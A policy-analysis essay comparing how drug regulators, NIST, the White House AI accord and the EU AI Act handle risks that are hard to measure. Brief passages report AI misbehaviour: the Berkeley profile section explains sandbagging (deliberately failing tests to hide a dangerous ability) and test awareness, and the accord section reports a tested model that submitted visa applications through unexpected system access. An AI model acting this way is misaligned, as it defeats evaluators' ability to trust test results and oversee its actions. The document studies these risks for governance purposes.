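Regulators do not always act quickly when they suspect that a drug is harmful. The FDA had 12 reports of QT-related problems with cisapride by January 1995, 131 by June 1997 and 341 by January 2000, and 80 of those 341 patients had died. The agency tried to manage the risk with stronger warnings to doctors, and the drug left general sale in the United States only in 2000.

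Reports are much less useful for harms like those of Vioxx. At the rates in the 2004 trial, a million users would have about 15,000 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in a year, compared with 7,800 without the drug. No doctor could tell which patients were among the extra 7,200, and few would think to report a heart attack in a 65-year-old as a side effect. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so FDA cannot turn them into a rate.

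In March 2026 the FDA replaced several older systems with a single one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, saying the old ones had been fragmented and had created blind spots. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, used the new system's public dashboard to examine more than 32 million reports. Faster access should help researchers notice an unusual cluster, but the system still depends on someone suspecting the drug and sending in a report.

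### Sentinel

In 2007, three years after the withdrawal of Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system that searches for harms without waiting for reports. The resulting system, Sentinel, uses insurance claims and health records. Insurers and hospitals run the same query on their own data and send back only totals. According to HigherGov, which tracks government contracts, the system must cover at least 100 million people.

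Sentinel can count everyone who took a drug, including those who came to no harm, so it can calculate rates. If a million of the people it covered had taken Vioxx, there would have been about 600 extra events a month. That would easily have been enough for FDA to notice if it had asked the right question and had a fair comparison group. The fair comparison group is harder to get, because doctors may have chosen Vioxx for older or sicker patients, who would have had more heart attacks on any painkiller. Only a randomised trial reliably rules that out.

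Claims data record what insurers paid for, so a harm that never leads to a bill may not appear in them. FDA has a formal category for questions that Sentinel's data cannot answer, and safety in pregnancy has been one of the difficult areas. According to minutes of a meeting with industry, FDA said that better links between datasets and better analysis could solve many of these problems.

Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes Sentinel as a complement to the FDA's other surveillance. The FDA is planning a successor, Sentinel 3.0. Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026) records a temporary contract with Harvard Pilgrim Health Care to keep the current system running.

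### Heart trials for diabetes drugs

Regulators can also require companies to count the severe harm directly. The FDA did this for diabetes drugs after a scare over rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia. The agency had approved the drug in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar, a surrogate for the damage that diabetes does over many years. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 98%.

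In December 2008, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out large increases in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. Before approval, the upper limit for the drug's risk relative to the comparison group had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company had to continue testing after approval.

How much testing this takes depends on the number of events. For a drug with no effect on the heart, and two groups of equal size, a trial that is to have a 90% chance of success needs about

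*D* = 42 / (ln *R*)²

events, where *R* is the ratio to rule out. For *R* = 1.8 that is 122 events, and for *R* = 1.3 it is 611. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events take about 30,000 patient-years, for instance 10,000 people for three years.

The trials found effects that blood sugar measurements could not have shown. In one trial of more than 16,000 patients, saxagliptin did not cause extra heart attacks, but 3.5% of those who took it were hospitalized for heart failure, against 2.8% on placebo. In another trial of about 7,000 people with diabetes and heart disease, 5.7% of those on empagliflozin died, against 8.3% on placebo. Doctors now prescribe drugs like empagliflozin partly to protect the heart.

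Rosiglitazone may have been less dangerous than it looked. The FDA restricted it in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the extra heart attacks. The agency's demanding rule may therefore have been a response to a false alarm, but it still led to some of the most useful evidence in diabetes care.

In 2020 FDA proposed to drop the fixed limits, since the completed trials had not found that new diabetes drugs caused more heart attacks, strokes and cardiac deaths. Its draft instead calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment, with 1,500 people treated for a year or more and 500 for two. That is still 15 times as many one-year patients as in ICH's general guideline. But if 2% of patients had one of these events each year, there would be only about 80 events among those on the drug. That is too few to rule out a 30% increase,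 so a danger as large as Nissen and Wolski estimated could go undetected.

### Confirmatory trials

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. After this accelerated approval, the company normally has to run a further trial to confirm that patients do better. Someone with a fatal cancer may sensibly accept the uncertainty, because some patients the drug could have helped would die waiting for proof of longer survival.

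Enforcement has been the weak point. FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth because fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, a measure that stood in for the babies' health. In a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, completed years later, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% on placebo, and the babies of women on the drug were no healthier. The manufacturer contested FDA's attempt to withdraw the approval, and FDA did not complete the withdrawal until April 2023.

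In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA explained that "under way" means, among other things, that the trial has a realistic completion date and, in general, has started enrolling patients. These changes should shorten the wait for evidence of benefit, but they will do less to reveal rare harms, because a trial just large enough to show that a drug works may have only a few hundred patients.

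## How do NIST's AI frameworks treat risks that cannot be measured?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework contains suggestions, so the ISO/IEC rule that every requirement must be verifiable did not apply, and NIST could ask organisations to deal with risks that nobody could yet test for.

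### Four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. If a bank wanted a chatbot to advise customers on debt, it would use "map" to work out who might use the chatbot and how bad advice could hurt them. Under "measure", it would test the advice, for instance by comparing it with human advisers' answers. Under "manage", it would decide whether to launch the chatbot, restrict it or drop it. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three functions, such as which executive answers for the result.

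NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) gives several reasons why AI risks are hard to measure. A company often builds on another firm's model without knowing how that firm tested it. Laboratory results may not hold with real customers. Experts have not agreed on reliable metrics, and people can game the ones that exist. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. For example, a bank with no test for whether its chatbot drives indebted customers to despair should not record that risk as zero.

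Two of the framework's subcategories apply this principle. In Measure 1.1, NIST asks companies to choose metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks", which puts importance ahead of ease of measurement. It also asks them to document properly the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". "Will not" covers risks that a company could measure but chooses not to, perhaps because the test is expensive. In Measure 3.2, NIST asks companies to consider ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or have no metrics yet. The bank might log complaints and have a debt counsellor read a sample of conversations each month.

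A company could satisfy Measure 1.1 by documenting an unmeasurable risk in one sentence, and the later steps do not clearly address that risk. Manage 1.2 ranks risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods", so a severe risk could come last because nobody has a method for treating it. Manage 4 calls for response plans for "identified and measured" risks. Read literally, that wording would not require the bank to have a plan for the risk it had documented as unmeasurable.

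NIST probably did not intend that. It also asks companies to document all the risk they have not removed, and tells them to stop development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present". But it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, and a company that cannot measure a catastrophic risk has to judge for itself whether one is present.

### Who checks?

NIST does not inspect companies, and the framework does not assign that job to anyone else. Companies may choose which subcategories to apply, so a firm can skip Measure 1.1 and Measure 3.2 and still say that it uses the framework. Independent assessors can carry out the regular assessments, but so can the company's own experts, as long as they were not front-line developers of the system. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives.

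A Texas act passed in 2025 gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance for generative AI. A company that substantially follows the guidance has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review. A court might then ask for the company's file on unmeasured risks, but only after something had gone wrong. The framework does not require companies to publish these files, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies keep them or whether the files have ever changed a decision.

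### Twelve risks of generative AI

In July 2024 NIST added a companion guide for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. President Biden had ordered it in 2023. The guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, defines twelve risks and suggests 212 actions. Each action is tagged with the risks it addresses. Many have more than one tag, so the numbers below add up to more than 212.

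| Risk | What it covers | Tagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | False or misleading content, including organised disinformation | 73 |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI, emotional attachment to it, unwarranted distrust of it | 58 |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, outputs that are too alike | 57 |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on AI systems themselves | 51 |
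| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, models and software from other firms | 36 |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 31 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm or crime | 31 |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | 29 |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | 28 |
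| Confabulation | Confident false statements, often called hallucinations | 18 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | 14 |
| Environmental impacts | Harm to ecosystems from the energy and other resources that AI uses | 4 |

The number of actions for each risk does not match how easily the risk can be measured. Testers can check for confabulation by comparing a model's answers with reliable sources, yet confabulation has fewer actions than weapons. Over-reliance has no agreed and affordable test, but it falls in the category with the second-highest number of actions. The number of actions does not match severity either, since weapons that could kill thousands of people have about half as many actions as bias.

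How NIST organised the work better explains the top of the table. It drew on a public working group that concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance. Much of the information integrity total is advice about provenance, which means where a text or image came from and whether someone has altered it.

NIST limited the profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base" and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. None of the twelve categories covers a model escaping its operators' control. Requiring evidence that a risk exists is different from requiring a repeatable test for it, but both requirements disadvantage severe harms that have not happened yet.

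NIST did not apply the filter strictly. It included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a risk category even though the studies it cited had found that language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond a search engine. The category was already in the draft that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) responded to in June.

### Bias and weapons compared

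For bias, the profile names three benchmarks that companies can run, including the Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. A tester can use them to see whether a model assumes, for example, that a surgeon is a man. The profile also lists statistical measures such as demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups) and equalised odds (equal error rates across groups).

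These measures can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in one group and 40 in the other would repay it. A tool that approved exactly those people would make no errors, so it would satisfy equalised odds. But it would fail demographic parity, because it would approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other. NIST does not choose between the measures or set a numerical limit, even though this risk is easy to test for.

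NIST's Generative AI Profile names no benchmark for CBRN weapons risks. NIST advises companies to write a test plan before they develop highly capable models and to verify that their systems "properly handle" questions about making weapons, but it does not define "properly". All 31 of the profile's suggested actions on CBRN also cover other risks, while 13 actions address only bias.

Measurability explains only part of this difference. NIST could have named WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that had been public since March 2024. The test would have been a crude proxy, because someone can know facts about a virus without being able to make a weapon. NIST may also have left the detail to a separate draft guide on the misuse of powerful models, which it released on the same day as the profile.

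The profile also contains some strict advice on CBRN weapons that does not depend on a benchmark. Companies should have a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk, involve national security professionals, protect whistleblowers and, where appropriate, remove weapons information from training data. NIST did not tag any of these four actions for bias. It set rules about the company's process for the severe hazard and metrics for the more testable one, as in aviation software.

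The profile's advice on unmeasurable risks is easier to miss. One suggested action is for companies to track "all GAI risks that cannot be measured quantitatively" and explain why they cannot be measured, but it is tagged only for information integrity. The only action suggested under Measure 3.2, consulting outsiders to identify emerging risks, is tagged for human-AI configuration and confabulation. A company that searched the tables for the CBRN tag would find neither action.

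### The Berkeley profile

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published their own profile of the NIST framework for developers of general-purpose AI models, which they updated to version 1.1 in January 2025. The profile keeps NIST's functions and subcategories but uses them to look for severe and catastrophic harm. Under Map 5.1, where NIST asks companies to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, the profile lists factors that could make an impact catastrophic, such as the possibility that many products fail at the same time because they rely on the same model.

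Version 1.1 has more on manipulation and deception, situational awareness, and sandbagging. A model with situational awareness can recognise, for example, that someone is testing it. A model that sandbags deliberately does badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability. Both make reassuring test results less trustworthy. If a model scores 20% on a test of weapons knowledge, its developer has to ask whether it lacks the knowledge or withheld it, and repeating the test will not show which.

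The Berkeley researchers also ask developers to set limits on the risk they will accept and to track important risks that they cannot yet measure. NIST's structure therefore had room for severe hazards without metrics, and NIST covered them more thinly because of what it chose to put under each heading. The researchers' task was easier in one respect, since they did not have to write something a government agency could publish as its own. Their profile is also voluntary, so developers can ignore it.

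### What politics removed and added

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The administration presented this as a defence of free speech. The plan is policy, not law, but NIST is part of the executive branch.

If NIST applied the same instruction to the Generative AI Profile, it would have to cut material from information integrity and bias, two of the three largest categories, and from environmental impacts, the smallest. Measurability cannot explain the choice of these categories, because bias has the most specific tests in the profile.

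The administration also added a hazard that is hard to test for. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, one of the orders requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Testers can check accuracy against known facts, but people who disagree about politics are unlikely to agree on which answers are neutral.

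In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's testing unit, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and said its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks". The phrase suggests a preference for risks that tests can show, but national security seems to have guided the choice at least as much. The department's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are among the most severe hazards in NIST's profile, and it did not list bias, which is also demonstrable. The severe risks most likely to be neglected are those that nobody has yet demonstrated.

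One of the Center's first evaluations, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures make the models easy to compare, but they count compliant answers whether or not those answers would help someone do harm.

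NIST's publications in early 2026 dealt mostly with methods and security. *NIST AI 600-1*, an unsigned online guide to the profile, lists a January outline of security controls for predictive AI, a February initiative on AI agents and a March report on monitoring AI systems after release. The report, NIST AI 800-4, maps gaps in six kinds of monitoring, and the guide describes human factors as the biggest blind spot. NIST had already suggested 58 actions in the profile for that area, which covers over-reliance and automation bias, but they evidently did not provide a way to monitor it.

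NIST's website still carries the framework's 2023 text, with a notice that a revision is in progress. In that text, NIST still asks companies to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reduces its terms to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

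The companies agreed on dates in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out five commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety.
- By the same date, hire an external auditor.
- By the same date, announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
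- By the same date in January, try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord.

An outsider could verify most of these by asking for a contract, a document or meeting minutes. It is much less clear what the auditors will examine, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing.

The White House has described one hazard in some detail, saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In September, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) had already listed protection against unintended access among the pact's terms. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news site, reports that the roadmap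 will also cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Unexpected access resembles the kind of risk that NIST left out of its 2024 profile as speculative, but it has since happened. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and that this incident prompted the first action of the administration's AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the task force then told companies to report incidents. The sequence resembles the history of drug law, where a disaster put a hazard on the agenda. But unexpected access is also fairly easy to detect, because companies can look for it in computer logs. Its place in the accord therefore cannot show whether the recent incident or the ease of detection mattered more.

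The White House's published statement does not define the "critical areas" that the controls will cover or specify how strict a minimum standard must be. The phrase "internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. An auditor would then check each company against its own rules, so a company with lax rules could pass more easily than one with demanding rules. For biosecurity, a minimum standard could be anything between a one-sentence promise to consider the risk and a test result above which the company will not release a model.

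## What has the EU AI Act turned into checkable requirements?

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike NIST's framework, but its duties for high-risk systems are just as broad. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" both for systems that sort CVs and for those that guide surgeons. The legislators left the details to harmonised standards. The first to appear in the Official Journal, in October 2026, covers quality management.

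### The Commission's ten subjects

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. In 2024 its science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), described what it expected of each standard in a policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its original request with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, which kept the same ten subjects.

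| Subject | What the JRC expected |
|---|---|
| Risk management | A process for finding and reducing risks to people, with tests to show that the measures work |
| Data | Ways to check that data are representative, correct and complete |
| Logging | A minimum set of events to record, such as times, software versions and user decisions |
| Transparency | The facts a buyer needs, including the system's limitations |
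| Human oversight | Rules for choosing oversight measures and testing them, with people where necessary |
| Accuracy | Rules for choosing metrics and thresholds |
| Robustness | Rules for testing how the system copes with errors and faults |
| Cybersecurity | Security objectives, and tests that cover attacks such as poisoned training data |
| Quality management | Company procedures for the whole life of the product, including monitoring after sale |
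| Conformity assessment | Procedures for checking a system, and criteria for the competence of those who check it |

Bias has no line of its own. The JRC deals with it mainly under data.

The request requires the committee to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. This is close to the ISO/IEC drafting rule, but it leaves more room for subjects without a good test. It also expressly allows rules about a company's process. The checklist for judging finished drafts is stricter. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. Officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

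The JRC also wanted precision, but mostly about how a company should choose its measures. For six of the ten subjects (risk management, logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity), it accepted that a general standard cannot, or need not, prescribe exact measures for every system.

Accuracy is the surprising item on that list, because it is one of the easiest properties of an AI system to measure. But the right measure depends on the use. If 60 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer, a tool that calls every scan healthy is 99.4% accurate and misses all 60. A minimum accuracy of 99% would allow that tool, yet it might rule out a useful one for sorting customer complaints. These standards may lack a numerical limit only because one document has to cover very different products, so its absence isn't good evidence that nobody could measure the hazard.

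### Risks to whom?

The committee could have saved time by adopting existing international standards. The two obvious candidates, both from 2023, were ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk. The JRC objected that international standards like these tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act is meant to protect individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights.

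ISO/IEC 23894 builds on a general risk standard, ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Suppose a bank's credit tool wrongly rejects 200 good customers a year, most of them from one small minority, and the bank loses €300 in earnings on each, or €60,000 in total. If correcting the tool costs €500,000, a manager who thinks only of the bank's objectives may reasonably leave it alone, even though some of those customers may have lost the chance to buy a home.

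The contrast is less sharp than this example suggests, because a bank may count avoiding discrimination among its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. The JRC found some of the standard's clauses worth borrowing, but the European Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, citing "foundational" differences in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the system. ISO/IEC 23894 has the additional problem that it contains only guidance, and the JRC points out that a document without requirements cannot support a presumption of conformity.

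This dispute has little to do with measurement, because the bank could verify its €60,000 loss exactly and still be assessing the wrong harm.

### Quality management came first

CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as the first published to support the Act. It applies to providers in any sector.

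According to a slide from BSI (2026), neither ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers three things the EU AI Act requires of providers: a strategy for complying with the Act, a procedure for reporting serious incidents, and arrangements for communicating with authorities. An auditor can check all three from documents and interviews. For incident reporting, the auditor might ask who decides whether an incident is serious, read the last few decisions, and check whether the reports went out on time.

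ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped write EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's approval notice, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), praises the standard for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify. This improves on a bare legal duty. But the standard covers only the duty to have a quality management system, so a company that follows it gets no presumption that its hiring tool is accurate or that its overseers notice mistakes.

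Verifiability probably helped quality management finish first. It also helped that the committee had existing examples to copy and did not have to agree on how much harm is too much. The result fits awkwardly with the Commission's own checklist, under which requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The Commission could hardly insist on that here, because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system.

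EN 18286 sets procedures that apply to minor and severe hazards alike, and it leaves the provider to determine which hazards matter. It therefore doesn't fit the critics' description of a standard full of rules on minor hazards such as hot handles.

### A risk standard without risk levels

The CEN-CENELEC draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for public comment in May 2026. It leaves providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so a provider cannot simply leave out discrimination. But its specific advice on rights, including how to set criteria for interfering with them, is in an informative annex of about five pages, which a provider may ignore.

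Under the draft, a criterion can be objective without containing a number. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, and a company can obtain such data by observation, measurement, testing or other means. Reviewing documents can be enough for verification.

Suppose two companies license the same CV-sorting software to sell under their own names. It wrongly rejects 3% of qualified women and 1% of qualified men. If the first company accepts a gap of up to five percentage points and the second accepts only one, the first can sell the tool as it is, while the second has to fix it first. Both could claim to have followed the standard if they can justify their criteria.

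There are good reasons to leave the levels open. The draft has to work for both exam scoring and medical devices, and no single limit would suit both. European law allows some interferences with rights if they are proportionate, which depends on the circumstances, and the annex has a section on how the protection of rights varies. A private committee that set an acceptable rate of discrimination would be making a decision that normally belongs to parliaments and courts. A fixed number can also become a target, as New York's impact ratio could have if the law had set a minimum.

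The draft also borrows some of its terms from ISO 14971, which already lets medical device makers set their own criteria. That comparison is less reassuring than it looks because most AI medical devices need a notified body's approval, whereas providers do their own conformity assessment for most of the uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. The first CV company would choose the five-point limit, measure the gap and declare that the tool had passed. An authority could challenge the declaration later, but once the Commission has cited the standard, the authority would have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

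The draft does restrain providers in some ways. They must write down a policy for setting their criteria and keep a risk management file, both of which an authority can examine. They must also judge the residual risk as a whole, so they can't approve many small risks individually without considering the total. The draft notes that other standards or laws can require specific methods for particular systems, so a later standard for hiring tools could set a limit.

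On balance, the case against universal numerical limits is strong for rights but weaker for physical injury, since the robot committee set limits for each part of the body. The larger weakness is that a company can sell the tool without anyone outside the company approving its criteria. A requirement for an independent reviewer to approve them would be easy to verify, and the committee would not have to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

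Leaving the levels open also shifts the problem that critics describe from the committee to providers. Each provider then has to choose between measurable and severe hazards, and providers too are under pressure to choose those they can test cheaply. The draft's definition of the state of the art may encourage this, because it refers to generally accepted good practice and does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. A provider with a well-known test for bias and only an experimental one for automation bias could defend using just the bias test.

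### An attempt to use benchmarks

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI turned the Act's broad principles into 18 technical requirements for language models. Their framework, COMPL-AI, draws on the Act's duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and matches the requirements with 27 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Many of the 12 models they tested did poorly on robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. The researchers attributed this partly to developers' focus on making models more capable.

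The gaps in the benchmarks are more useful here than the scores, which are now out of date. The researchers found no adequate tool for some requirements, such as explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Some benchmarks covered only a small part of a requirement. The copyright test, for example, checked whether models would reproduce passages from a selection of books, so a model that copied photographs or news articles could pass.

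COMPL-AI shows that it is possible to score models against much of the Act without waiting for a committee. A committee might still hesitate to make such scores binding, because a benchmark tests a model in isolation, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to a system with an intended use. The same language model could be safe enough for summarising job adverts but too unreliable for rejecting applicants. Doing well on COMPL-AI also wouldn't give a company a presumption of conformity, because the framework is not a harmonised standard and has no other official status under the Act.

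### The other drafts

CEN-CENELEC put logging, transparency and human oversight in prEN 18229-1, the draft with the clauses on automation bias. Its public comment period closed in October. Logging is probably the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can trigger an event and see whether the log contains it. A separate 26-page draft, listed in iTeh Standards' *M/613*, a catalogue of work under the request, describes how AI systems should record events, for use alongside a risk management system. Accuracy and robustness are covered in a second part, prEN 18229-2, and bias in prEN 18283. EN 18286 remains the only standard that the Commission is known to have cited under the Act.

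All this work is late. The June 2025 request gave the standards bodies about ten weeks, until 31 August, although they had already reported significant delays in 2024. The JRC had noted that the committee struggled even to agree on which new documents to start. In October 2025, the standards bodies adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the end of 2026.

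Under these measures, a draft can also skip the formal vote if the result of the public enquiry is positive. The committee deals with any comments in the next edition. This saves months, but if a hospital or trade union points out that a draft neglects a severe hazard, the first edition may be published without a fix. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that every national member and stakeholder could still comment.

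The quality management draft went to enquiry in late 2025, and the Commission cited the finished standard in the Official Journal about a year later. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around the spring of 2027 and the human oversight standard a few months later. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so it may need an extension.

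### Later deadlines

The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators cited the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. Companies could have complied without the standards, but they would have had to work out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy meant.

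Because of this delay, the lack of agreed, checkable criteria affected every hazard in the high-risk rules. Those rules will not protect an applicant whom a biased tool rejects in early 2027, even though bias is easier to test for than most of the hazards they cover. But if the duties had applied on time, small companies would have paid for legal advice on vague terms, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted those terms differently.

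The amendment also changed the Act's requirement on staff understanding of AI. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support the development of that understanding. An inspector can more easily check that a hospital ran a course than that its doctors know when to distrust a scan-reading tool. The legislators' stated reason was to reduce the burden on companies, particularly small ones, so easier checking may have been only a side effect.

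The amendment removed an obstacle to measuring bias. A company can't compare error rates between ethnic groups if it isn't allowed to know which group each person belongs to. New York's auditors had a similar problem because they often lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The amendment extended this permission, with the same safeguards, to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. Legislators can therefore make a hazard more measurable when they decide it matters enough.

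### Who writes the standards?

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards, came from companies or consultancies. In a later complaint to the Ombudsman, it said a few large companies dominated the work.

The Commission disputes this picture. A survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, launched in March 2025, found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two results may differ partly because they classify people differently. For example, one could count a self-employed consultant as a consultancy and the other as an independent. Outsiders would find this hard to settle because the committee's membership list does not give employers, and the code of conduct forbids participants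 to reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

Membership numbers are a rough guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that groups with expertise in fundamental rights took part far more in this work than in other product safety work. But limited funding restricts what these organisations can do. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 to cover standards on every subject, while a large technology company can pay several engineers to follow AI alone.

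The Commission also argues that industry must be central because it has the technical knowledge and will use the standards. The Commission rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, which would exclude anyone whose employer sells AI systems. In October 2026 it proposed wider reforms to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports.

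Industry influence is a serious alternative to measurability as an explanation for the standards. A company that sells hiring tools benefits from choosing its own acceptable error rate, so a standard without fixed levels suits it whether or not the errors can be measured. However, civil society groups also had reason to oppose fixed levels for rights, since setting a number would have implied that some discrimination was acceptable. Outsiders cannot tell who argued for what without the committee's minutes and working papers. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and the Commission maintains that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

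The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. Her office publicised her request for more openness from the standards bodies on 27 November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, so the Commission would mostly have to persuade them.

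## Do rules for the most capable AI models start from severity?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how. The Code requires companies to address weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, although neither hazard has an agreed and affordable test. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules cover whatever is easy to measure.

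Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the Code, which took nine months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. The *Code of Practice Explorer*, a copy of the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes a warning that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code is weaker in that respect than a harmonised standard.

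### How six risks became four

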